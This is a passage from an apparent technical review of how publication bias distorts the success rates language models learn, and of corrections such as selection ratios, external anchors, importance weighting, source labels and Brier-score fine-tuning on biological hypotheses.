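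Deciding how widely to share weights is difficult. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Mathur and VanderWeele that found mostly mild publication bias across medicine and psychology, but considerably more severe bias in developmental psychology. One ratio for all of psychology would be too low for that field. In political science, 6.3% of preregistered articles had null-only abstracts, compared with 1.7% of articles overall. If preregistered articles had the same base rate as articles overall, their selection ratio was about 7 instead of 26. One compromise is to give each group its own ratio but pull it towards the average of similar groups, most strongly where the group has little data.

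### External anchors

An external anchor is data from outside the corpus that shows the outcomes of all attempts in some group. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* used a list of research grants to identify 55 trials of psychological treatments for depression that began with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen had never led to a publication, so the study team asked the researchers who ran them for the data. In comparisons with control groups, the average effect was 0.52 SD in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones. Adding the unpublished studies reduced the estimate to 0.39.

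A developer could use such a list to measure the combined effect of all the filters. They would search the corpus for every trial on the list and calculate the ratio of documents per successful trial to documents per failed trial. This is the ratio the model was exposed to, so it includes the effects of copying, crawling and curation, and no weight function is needed. The developer could then apply the ratio to similar fields that have no registry. Lee has so far only proposed a related test, which would compare published and registry success rates across medical subfields and check whether language models make larger errors where those rates differ more.

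Even an anchor without outcomes can help. Suppose a public register lists 1,000 projects, half with large teams and half with small ones, but doesn't record how they turned out. In fact 40% of the large-team projects and 10% of the small-team ones succeed, and 60% of successes and 6% of failures get reported. The corpus then contains:

| Team | Reported successes | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
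| Large | 120 | 18 |
| Small | 30 | 27 |

To correct for a selection ratio of r, we count each failure r times, which gives 120 + 18r large-team projects and 30 + 27r small-team ones. The register shows that these totals should be equal, and they are equal only when r is 10. The corrected counts are then 150 successes and 450 failures, which give the true base rate of 25%.

The calculation assumes that team size affects the chance of a report only through the outcome. If large teams were also 20% more likely to report any given outcome, the same method would give a ratio of 21 and a base rate of 14.5%. The calculation also needs some reported failures. The successes alone, 120 and 30, show that large teams succeed four times as often, but the rates could be 40% and 10% or 80% and 20%.

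*External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) applies similar reasoning to clinical trials. The severity of illness in a trial's control group corresponds to team size. If treatments show larger effects in sicker patients, and larger effects are more likely to be published, then the control groups in published trials will be sicker than eligible patients typically are. Surveys of the patient population show how sick eligible patients typically are.

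Dan and colleagues prove that one can then recover the relative chances of publication if severity doesn't directly affect publication and the survey matches the patients in all completed trials. A base rate needs only these relative chances, though the overall publication rate still has to come from registries. They estimate average effects, so estimating a base rate would require a further calculation from the fitted distribution.

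They used simulations to compare the method with eleven standard ones, including ordinary pooling with no correction. Each simulation started with 200 studies, of which roughly 55 to 100 were published, and the true average effect was 0.20. The table shows some of the results under two filters, one where the probability of publication rose smoothly with the z-score and one where it jumped at fixed p-values. Coverage is the share of 90% intervals that contained the true value, so it should be 90%.

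| Method | Average error, smooth filter | Coverage | Average error, step filter | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.103 | 0% | +0.098 | 0% |
| Step-function model | +0.065 | 17% | +0.064 | 14% |
| Simplified version of RoBMA | +0.101 | 17% | +0.095 | 16% |
| PET regression | −0.010 | 88% | −0.011 | 88% |
| External anchor | +0.006 | 88% | +0.017 | 93% |

The step-function model did badly even when the filter was a step function, because its estimates often reached the limit of their permitted range. PET, the simpler half of PET-PEESE, used no outside data and did about as well as the external anchor. The anchor had an advantage in harder cases. When smaller studies had larger true effects and study size also influenced publication, ordinary pooling gave 0.77 or more, while the anchored estimate was 0.195. These results assume a correct anchor, and in other simulations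 the bias grew in proportion to the error in the anchor's average.

The test on real data is less convincing. Dan and colleagues took 83 comparisons of antidepressants with placebo, removed the 12 unpublished ones and applied the method to the remaining 71. It reduced the estimated effect from 0.31 to 0.22, compared with a benchmark of 0.248 from all 83. But they report that a plain recalculation of the benchmark gives 0.285, which is closer to the uncorrected estimate than to the corrected one. The anchor came from the trials' own control groups instead of a population survey, so the test provides little evidence about how well an outside anchor works.

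Their insomnia example shows how an anchor can mix two corrections. Published trials of sleeping pills gave an average effect on sleep time of 0.34 SD. Correcting for selection reduced this to 0.15, and adjusting the estimate to apply to less severely affected patients than those in the published trials reduced it to −0.07. The second reduction reflects the change in patients, not missing trials. A corpus correction also needs to separate the two, because a registry of large drug trials may describe a different population of attempts from the one a user asks about.

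### Machine-learning papers

Selection models are particularly hard to fit to machine learning papers. The papers often lack standard errors, the field has no equivalent of a trial registry, and success usually means beating a baseline that the authors chose.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) had the first problem. It reviewed techniques such as model cascades, which try a cheap model before an expensive one, and recorded whether each report found an improvement but not the effect size. It therefore couldn't use tests based on the link between effects and standard errors. Instead, it compared how often preprints and papers from named journals or conferences reported improvements. That comparison can reveal selection by journals and conferences, but it can't detect experiments that nobody wrote up, which accounted for most of the loss in the TESS archive.

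In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) analysed 92 open language models to find which design choices go with better benchmark scores. They adjusted for small-study bias with PET-PEESE, a standard correction. After the correction, rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) were associated with a gain of 1.5 percentage points, and grouped-query attention (a memory-saving design) with a gain of 3.4 points (interval 0.6 to 6.3).

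Each correction used only about six benchmarks, very few for a regression. The corrections may also have addressed the wrong filter. The researchers calculated the effects themselves on a fixed set of benchmarks, so no journal had selected those effects for being large. Selection is more likely to act on whole models, because developers tend to release the ones that do well. The paper acknowledges that designs nobody trained or reported cannot be observed, and its correction is not meant to cover them.

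Authors can introduce a different kind of error through their choice of baseline. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard numerical method. Machine learning did better in 76 of them (93%) and worse in four. But 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough machine-learning solution with a much more accurate standard one, although the standard method would also have been faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven.

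They also found signs of missing failures. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. They then looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers in the field know to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Only five of those papers (8%) gave the speed comparison in their abstracts, whereas 61 of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods (80%) did. This suggests a selection ratio of about 10 for abstracts. That is probably too high, because the review included the 76 articles only if they reported a speed comparison, and the 60 papers did not have to meet that condition.

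### Missing failures and false successes

A weak baseline turns a failure into a reported success, and a selection ratio can't turn it back. Data on antidepressants show how much this matters. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison by Turner and colleagues of journal articles with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials and 14 of the others, and *Reporting bias in medical research* adds that 11 of those 14 articles conveyed a positive outcome. The apparent success rate therefore depends on which errors are corrected:

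| Correction | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Add the 23 unpublished trials | 66% |
| Correct the 11 wrong labels | 73% |
| Both | 51% |

The missing trials raised the published odds of success by a factor of 2.5, and the wrong labels raised them by a further factor of 6. Dividing the published odds by 2.5, the true ratio of publication chances, would lower the success rate only from 94% to 86%. This correction is even less effective than adding the missing trials, because it gives more weight only to the three published failures that were labelled as failures.

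A ratio of 15 would restore the average to 51%, but it would not correct the 11 false successes. A model trained on the reweighted text would still learn the wrong outcomes for those trials, and perhaps the wrong lessons about which kinds of trial succeed.

Researchers should therefore correct the labels first. They could audit a random sample of published successes, estimate what share hold up and apply a selection ratio to the corrected counts. In the antidepressant data, 37 of the 48 apparent successes hold up. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons, but they mostly chose highly cited articles, so researchers can't use the results to estimate that share for fluid solvers.

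Studies that leave out their failed outcomes need another remedy. *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (Burgwinkel, Fontana and Held, 2026) uses the reported results to fill in the missing ones many times, then gives more weight to the versions in which the missing effects are weaker. The amount of extra weight is an assumption, which the paper varies to see how the conclusion changes. The method requires knowing which outcomes a study measured but didn't report. A language model could help identify them by comparing a paper's methods section or registered plan with its results.

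For fluid solvers, even a perfect audit would give only the success rate among published comparisons. Counting the solvers that researchers built, found to be slow and never wrote about would require another source, such as the research groups' experiment logs.

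## Can the training corpus be reweighted or supplied with failures?

A developer who has estimated the selection ratio can use it before training, either to give the surviving reports of failure more weight or to look for missing failures and add them to the corpus.

### Weighting each report by its chance of appearing

Importance weighting applies the idea behind meta-analysts' inverse-probability weighting to the examples a model learns from. If an example x has probability q(x) in the full population and p(x) in a biased sample, it gets the weight q(x)/p(x). Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity that makes this work for any quantity f:

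∫ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × f(x) dx = ∫ q(x) × f(x) dx

Reweighting gives each reported attempt a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being reported. An attempt's probability among reported attempts is proportional to its probability among all attempts times that chance, so the weight cancels the effect of selective reporting. The weighted average over reported attempts therefore equals, in expectation, the plain average over all attempts.

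In the example of 1,000 ideas, the weights are 1/0.6 for successes and 1/0.06 for failures, which turn the 120 published successes back into 200 and the 48 published failures back into 800. Only the relative weights matter, so a developer could equally use 1 and 10, the selection ratio. The average loss for a model that gives "worked" probability q then becomes

−0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.2, the true base rate, instead of 0.71.

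The correction holds on average, but a small corpus can be far from the average. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas succeed, and 12 of those successes are published. We would expect about 5 published failures, but about a quarter of the time the number will be either at most 2 or at least 8.

| Published failures | Unweighted success rate | Weighted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 38% |
| 5 | 71% | 19% |
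| 8 | 60% | 13% |

Even in the middle row, the five failures carry 81% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is about 7.5 for these 17 documents. Weighting therefore more than doubles the variance of the model's estimates of other quantities, such as how much a typical idea costs. If all five failures come from one laboratory, the model may also learn to associate that laboratory's habits with failure in general.

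Developers already adjust how much each part of a training corpus counts. *XDoGE* (2025) repeats documents in languages that have little text. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reweights whole domains and reports better task performance, but does not evaluate the effect on inherited biases. Recovering a success rate, however, requires weights based on how often each outcome gets reported, not on what improves a benchmark.

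It is also unclear how much reweighting would correct a model's answers to direct questions about untested ideas, because those answers may draw on other text that the weights don't apply to.

### Failures that never appear

Reweighting cannot restore a kind of failure that has no reports. Suppose 400 of the 800 failed ideas ran out of money before anyone tested them, and nobody writes about those. The other 400 were tested and did not work, and 12% of them are published, which again gives 48 reports. Weighting those reports by 1/0.12 recovers only the 400 tested failures and gives a success rate of 33%.

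A developer who knew the overall reporting rate of 6% could use it instead and get back to 20%. But all 800 failures would then look like tests with negative results, and the model would learn that projects never run out of money. Its forecasts would be right on average but still too high for underfunded projects.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that training on more of the same data cannot recover knowledge of unpublished failures. Their example is battery research, where several groups may have screened a family of materials and dropped it without publishing a negative result.

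### Networks that stop responding to weights

Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights can lose their effect on large networks as training continues. They trained networks to classify pictures as cats or dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared.

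This happens because a large network can eventually fit every training example almost perfectly. Its loss on each example is then close to zero, so multiplying that loss by ten makes little difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory for the finding, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the simplest case. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't move the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes.

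Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. The usual loss, cross-entropy, falls off exponentially as the model becomes surer of a right answer. When they replaced it with a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. However, this loss is designed to classify examples correctly rather than to give accurate probabilities. In one case they analysed, the best weights were roughly the cube of the usual ones. A weight of 10 would become 1,000, and a model whose probabilities reflected that weight would put the success rate in our example at about 0.25%.

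The problem is probably less serious in pretraining than these experiments suggest. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the results under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A model that sees most documents only a few times should still respond to their weights. The risk is greater for a small set of failure reports that a developer repeats many times during training. Penalising large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose it.

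In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, even where weighting did not. In our example, keeping one in ten of the published successes leaves 12 successes and 48 failures, which gives the correct success rate of 20%. But the model loses whatever else it could have learned from the 108 discarded reports.

Repeating the failures avoids that waste. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that changing how often examples appear tends to work better than multiplying their loss, although the two are statistically equivalent. Giving one document ten times the weight causes a single large update, whereas showing it ten times spreads the change over several smaller ones. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also finds that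 repetition can make the updates much less variable.

### Learning the wording instead of the rate

Repeating the same 48 failure reports ten times in training may cause the model to memorise them. It would then predict failure for those 48 ideas without predicting it more often for similar ones.

*FictionalQA* (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models quickly learned to reproduce the invented documents word for word. Their loss on similar, unseen documents fell at first and then rose. So early repetition teaches something general, and a developer could stop before the loss starts to rise.

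*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found both effects when pretraining models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It repeated a small set of children's stories within a much larger corpus. The repetition improved the models' predictions of new stories, but they also memorised the repeated ones. The paper proposes a way to confine the memorised text to separate parts of the network, which looks useful for rare failure reports. However, neither study measured whether a model learned correct frequencies, and predicting the next word of a new story is a different test from stating how often ideas fail.

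### Adding failures

Real records of failed attempts would avoid most of these problems, but a developer would have to add the right number. In our example, the corpus is missing 752 failures, but it also contains only 120 of the 200 successes. Adding all the missing failures would therefore give a success rate of 13%, which is too low. To get the correct rate, the developer would have to either add the 80 missing successes as well or stop after adding 432 failures.

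Chemists have the most experience with supplying models with failures, because they keep records of reactions that didn't work. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. In 2022, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues also argued that failed experiments are important for predicting chemical reactivity.

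In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether failed reactions could help train a language model that predicts the product of a reaction. They first trained the model on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, then compared two ways of improving it on a narrow class of reactions. They fine-tuned one version on successful reactions and trained the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a classifier trained to distinguish successful reactions from 748 failed ones.

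| Successful reactions available | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, fine-tuning didn't improve on the original model, but training with the failures did. With 220, fine-tuning did better. Because the two versions differ in training method as well as data, the table doesn't isolate the value of the failures. Toniato and colleagues made the failures by moving a halogen atom to the wrong place in the product, rather than taking them from laboratory experiments.

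They also used real results from high-throughput experiments, in which chemists test many combinations of ingredients. In these experiments, the version with failures was slightly better both when successes were scarce (64.4% against 61.0%) and when they were not (89.1% against 87.7%).

Lee cites this work as early support for the idea that publishing failures would correct the bias in a model's training data. But Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that worked, so a model that predicted success for every reaction could get a perfect score.

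### Generated failures

Real failures are scarce, so chemists often generate artificial ones. In *Judging Chemical Reaction Practicality From Positive Sample only Learning* (2019), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used chemical rules to produce possible reactions and removed any that appeared in a collection of 20 million known ones. They treated the rest as failures, assuming that a reaction nobody has reported probably doesn't work.

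A developer who adds generated failures to a training corpus also sets its success rate. Jiang and colleagues kept 100,000 generated failures because their computer's memory was limited. Adding these to the 1.76 million successes they took from journals gives a success rate of 95%, while adding them to the 269,000 from patents gives 73%. In the laboratory records they used for testing, 66% of reactions worked. A model trained on such a mixture may learn which reactions look doubtful, but its average forecast will reflect the success rate the developer chose.

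The generated failures may also be mislabeled. In *FREA* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2026), two chemists judged 751 reactions without knowing where they came from. A reaction counted as feasible if some reasonable conditions would produce the target. The chemists judged 33 of 289 generated "failures" feasible, along with 79 of 93 reactions with a recorded yield of zero. Those 79 failed when someone tried them, but they might work under other conditions. They therefore count as failures when predicting whether a particular experiment will succeed, but not when predicting whether the reaction is possible.

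Yu and colleagues then trained a reaction model for one more round, with and without a mixture of generated failures. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random feasible reaction above a random infeasible one. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Source of test reactions | Without generated failures | With generated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from synthesis-planning models | 77.8 | 77.0 |
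| Zero-yield records | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Recorded reactions altered by language models | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| Generated reactions | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Average | 71.4 | 75.2 |

The biggest gain was on reactions made by the same methods as the training failures. There was no gain on proposals from planning models, which chemists most need to screen. Each figure comes from a single training run, and none of the differences for individual sources was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

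Adding low-quality failures can also make results worse. In a separate experiment, failures from one generation method lowered the average from 71.7 to 65.4. The chemists had judged only 77% of that method's reactions infeasible, compared with about 93% for three of the other methods, so wrong labels may partly explain the drop.

AUROC measures discrimination only, so even a clear gain would not show that a model had learned the base rate.

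### Successes and a list of attempts

Treating every unreported attempt as a failure is the crudest form of positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on known positives and on unlabelled cases that could be positive or negative. Suppose a register lists all 1,000 ideas that were tried but not their outcomes, and only successes are published. We can identify 120 successes. Of the other 880 ideas, 80 also worked. Counting all 880 as failures gives a success rate of 12%, when the true rate is 20%. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that this shortcut can seriously bias a model's probabilities.

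A common correction assumes that every success has the same chance, c, of being reported. As *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, it follows that

chance of success given x = chance of a reported success given x / c

If c is 0.6, dividing 12% by it recovers the base rate of 20%. But if c were 0.3, the same data would imply a base rate of 40%, and if c were 0.12, they would imply that every idea worked. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) makes the general point that few labelled positives can mean either that positives are rare or that few of them get labelled. As with the selection ratio, we can't tell which from the data alone.

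One way to estimate c is to assume that some recognisable group of attempts always succeeds. If 60% of that group appear as reported successes, then c must be 0.6. The assumption may be reasonable for sorting images, but it is hard to think of a group of new ideas that always work. If c is 0.6 but the best group succeeds only half the time, 30% of the group will appear as reported successes. The estimate of c will then be 0.3, and the estimated base rate will be 40% instead of 20%.

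The assumption of a constant c is doubtful too. Suppose large and small companies both succeed 20% of the time, but large ones report 90% of their successes and small ones 30%. The reported success rates are then 18% and 6%, and dividing them by the average c of 0.6 gives 30% and 10% instead of 20% for both. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) lets the chance of a label depend on a case's features, and its models did better than those that assume a constant c. The method assumes a mathematical form for that dependence, so like a selection model, it can give wrong estimates if the form is incorrect.

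A more reliable solution is to follow up a random sample of the unlabelled attempts. If researchers found out what happened to 100 ideas chosen at random from the whole register, they could estimate the base rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The positive-unlabelled model could then use the larger set of reported successes to learn which kinds of idea are more likely to succeed.

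### Labelling documents by source

A developer could label each training document with its source instead of changing its weight. In psychology, the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of standard papers and 44% of Registered Reports. If every paper began with a label for its format, a model could learn both rates, and a user could ask for a forecast under the Registered Report label, where the filter is weaker.

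Labels of this kind are practical. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match one trained without labels. Its accuracy on a set of common-sense questions also depended on the web address at the start of the prompt: 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose developers labelled its training text by source, domain, language and content type, with separate types for papers and web pages.

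The closest test of whether a model learns a different answer for each label comes from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained models on news articles with and without labels for web address, country and continent. It then asked the models questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and counted how often a model's preference switched correctly when the label in the prompt changed.

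| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped by only 2 or 3 percentage points, and even the better model failed to switch for three quarters of the pairs. Larger models might do much better, since the switching rate more than tripled between the two sizes. But a success rate may be harder to learn than the name of an agency, because the model has to estimate it from many documents rather than read it in one.

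Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. Someone asking about a new idea may well give only a sentence or two.

A label that only warns about a source is less promising. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents, each opening with a warning that it was false. The models could recognise the warning when asked, but training on the documents still made them more likely to believe the claims. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on similar research, reports that beliefs also persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source. A note saying that a journal rarely prints null results might therefore do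 little to stop a model from learning the journal's success rate.

Source labels make the model's task easier, because it only has to keep the rates for different sources separate and the user chooses which one to apply. But it is hard to find a label that represents all attempts. Registered Reports contain an unusual share of replications, so their 44% success rate might not apply to new hypotheses, even if the model learned it perfectly. A trial registry would be a better choice if it includes the results of nearly every trial and the user's question is about the kind of trial it covers.

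## Can fine-tuning on known outcomes restore the rate?

A developer who can't repair the pretraining corpus could fine-tune the model on attempts with known outcomes. The model takes a description of each attempt, outputs a probability of success and receives a score based on what happened. Whether this restores the base rate depends on the scoring rule and on where the outcomes come from.

### What a proper score teaches

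The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a share p of the attempts in the fine-tuning set succeed, and the model gives each of them the same probability q. Its average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the model scores best when it outputs the true frequency. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the model can distinguish different kinds of attempt, the same argument applies within each kind.

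But p is the success rate in the fine-tuning set. In the example of 1,000 ideas, fine-tuning on all of them would teach the model a rate of 20%, and fine-tuning on only the 168 published ones would teach it 71%. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is also proper, so it leads to 71% for the same reason. Undoing a filter therefore requires a different set of outcomes rather than a different proper score.

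Rewarding only correct answers would be worse. If 20% of ideas work and the model gets one point for each correct answer, it scores highest by always predicting failure, which averages 0.8 points per idea. It gains nothing by expressing doubt. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier term to the reward, which penalises confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. This teaches a model how often its own answers are right, which is different from how often ideas work.

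Researchers already use the Brier score to train models that forecast events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses it as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, and *FutureWorld* (2026) does the same with live questions, giving the reward after the event. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises them. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that improving a proper score means shrinking the sum of two gaps, one from information the forecaster lacks and one from misjudging what the information it has implies. A wrong base rate usually contributes to the second gap, so a better score alone doesn't show that the base rate has improved.

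### 96,000 biological hypotheses

The most detailed test of this kind of training on scientific hypotheses is EDB-Bio, which Igoe, Grand and colleagues released with *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Its 96,000 training hypotheses come equally from three sources. Tahoe hypotheses state that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, DepMap hypotheses state that a cancer cell line needs a gene to grow, and hypotheses from a catalogue of genome-wide association studies (GWAS) state that a genetic variant raises or lowers a trait. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that a withheld result supports the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues balanced each source so that half of its hypotheses were supported.

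Ibis0 has three versions, all trained from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two were trained by reinforcement learning on the Brier score, one to answer immediately and the other to reason first. The third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text and was trained on the logarithmic loss. The table gives averages over 2,000 test hypotheses from each source. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUROC measures discrimination, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The last two columns show the effect of Platt rescaling, a correction explained below.

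| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score, rescaled | Calibration error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | | |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 | 0.232 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.70 | 0.215 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 | 0.206 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
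| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 | 0.192 | 0.017 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.026 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 | 0.171 | 0.021 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well, but they would have scored better by answering 50% every time. That constant forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, and both models did significantly worse, with 95% intervals entirely above 0.25, though Igoe and colleagues describe their scores as not significantly better. The models' forecasts were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, which is misleading because a model that gives hypotheses a 10% chance when 40% of them turn out to be supported is too confident that they are false.

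Training on the Brier score cut the calibration error of the version that answers immediately from 0.310 to 0.032 and also improved its ranking. Reasoning before answering had helped the untrained model but no longer helped after training. Some test results, including 53% of those from GWAS, had appeared as evidence in the training data, but excluding them changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

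Platt rescaling adjusts a model's forecasts after the fact:

ln(new odds) = a × ln(stated odds) + b

Igoe and colleagues chose a and b separately for each model and source, using half of the test hypotheses to correct the other half. This made GPT-5.6-sol about as well calibrated as the rescaled Ibis0 models, while its ranking barely changed. They point out that rescaling needs known outcomes from the same field and conclude that it can't replace training. But training needed 32,000 known outcomes per source, and rescaling needed about 1,000. A developer who only wants the right average would do better to rescale. After every model had been rescaled, the remaining benefit of training was better discrimination.

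Igoe and colleagues also tested whether better probabilities help in choosing experiments. They used the Ibis0 classifier to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty the most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose. This comparison is biased towards Ibis0, because the same classifier measured the information gained. The method was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 when judged by the probability assigned to the correct answer.

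### Are the low forecasts a mistake?

The answer depends on how often such hypotheses are true outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of Tahoe measurements are significant, and only 9.7% of the gene and cell-line pairs in DepMap are dependencies. Igoe and colleagues had to oversample supported hypotheses to make them 50% of the benchmark, which is equivalent to a filter with a selection ratio of about 10. The natural rate for Tahoe hypotheses could be lower than 9%, because each one names a direction, and a random guess would be wrong half the time.

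The standard prompts didn't mention the balancing. A forecaster who knew the natural rate and nothing else would have done very badly on the benchmark:

| Forecast for every hypothesis | Brier score if 50% are supported | Brier score if 9% are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.418 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Differences between the sources suggest the models were using something like natural rates. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.33 on Tahoe and 0.31 on DepMap, but only 0.08 on GWAS, where most catalogue entries are positive findings. On GWAS it also beat the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.202. If its Tahoe errors were all in one direction, its average forecast there was about 17%, closer to the natural 9% than to 50%.

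However, natural rates do not seem to explain the whole error, because it remained when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%. The instruction improved calibration only modestly and made discrimination worse. In OptimismBench, models repeated a stated base rate exactly, but they had no other evidence to combine it with. In Tahoe, 88% of the results shown as evidence were inconclusive, and a model shown mostly null results for a gene may reasonably predict another. General caution may also contribute, since *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports that untuned models gave late-stage cancer trials an average 66% to 71% chance of completion, when 75% were completed.

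The models also overreacted to new evidence, an error separate from the prior. Igoe and colleagues measured how far each new piece of evidence moved a forecast and compared this with how much the odds of support actually changed. The correct ratio of actual to stated change is 1. It was 0.13 for Qwen3 answering immediately, so its updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for the Ibis0 version that answers immediately. The two commercial models fell in between. Random variation in a model's answers somewhat exaggerates the measured overreaction. Still, a model with a sensible base rate could be poorly calibrated because it updates too much on each result.

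The Platt corrections could help separate these errors. If a model's only mistake on Tahoe was to use a natural rate of 9%, the best correction would have *a* near 1 and *b* near ln 10 (2.3). If *a* were well below 1, that would mean the model's forecasts were also too extreme. The models' individual forecasts are public, so checking this wouldn't require new ones. A more direct test would score the same models on hypotheses sampled at their natural rate.

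### Transfer to a new field

Fine-tuning would be far more useful if calibration learned in one field carried over to fields without known outcomes. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three sources and tested it on the third. They split its Brier score into calibration and discrimination parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, and its square root, shown below in percentage points, gives the typical size of that gap.

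| Source left out of training | Gap, untrained Qwen3 | Gap, trained on the other two | Gap, trained on all three | Brier score, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 36 | 15 | 6 | 0.254 |
| DepMap | 29 | 19 | 9 | 0.234 |
| GWAS | 34 | 23 | 10 | 0.299 |

By their measure, the classifier kept 58% to 86% of its improvement in calibration on the new source but essentially none of its improvement in discrimination. It beat a constant forecast of 50% only on DepMap.

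All three sources had the same success rate, so this result may not show that calibration transfers. A model that had learned only to answer 50% would have shown a more extreme version of the same pattern, with no calibration error and no discrimination. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing may explain the result. If the new field had a natural rate of 9%, a model whose predictions still averaged 50% would be 41 points too high on average. A user who knew the new field's rate could shift the odds to match it, but the rate would then come from the user, not the training.

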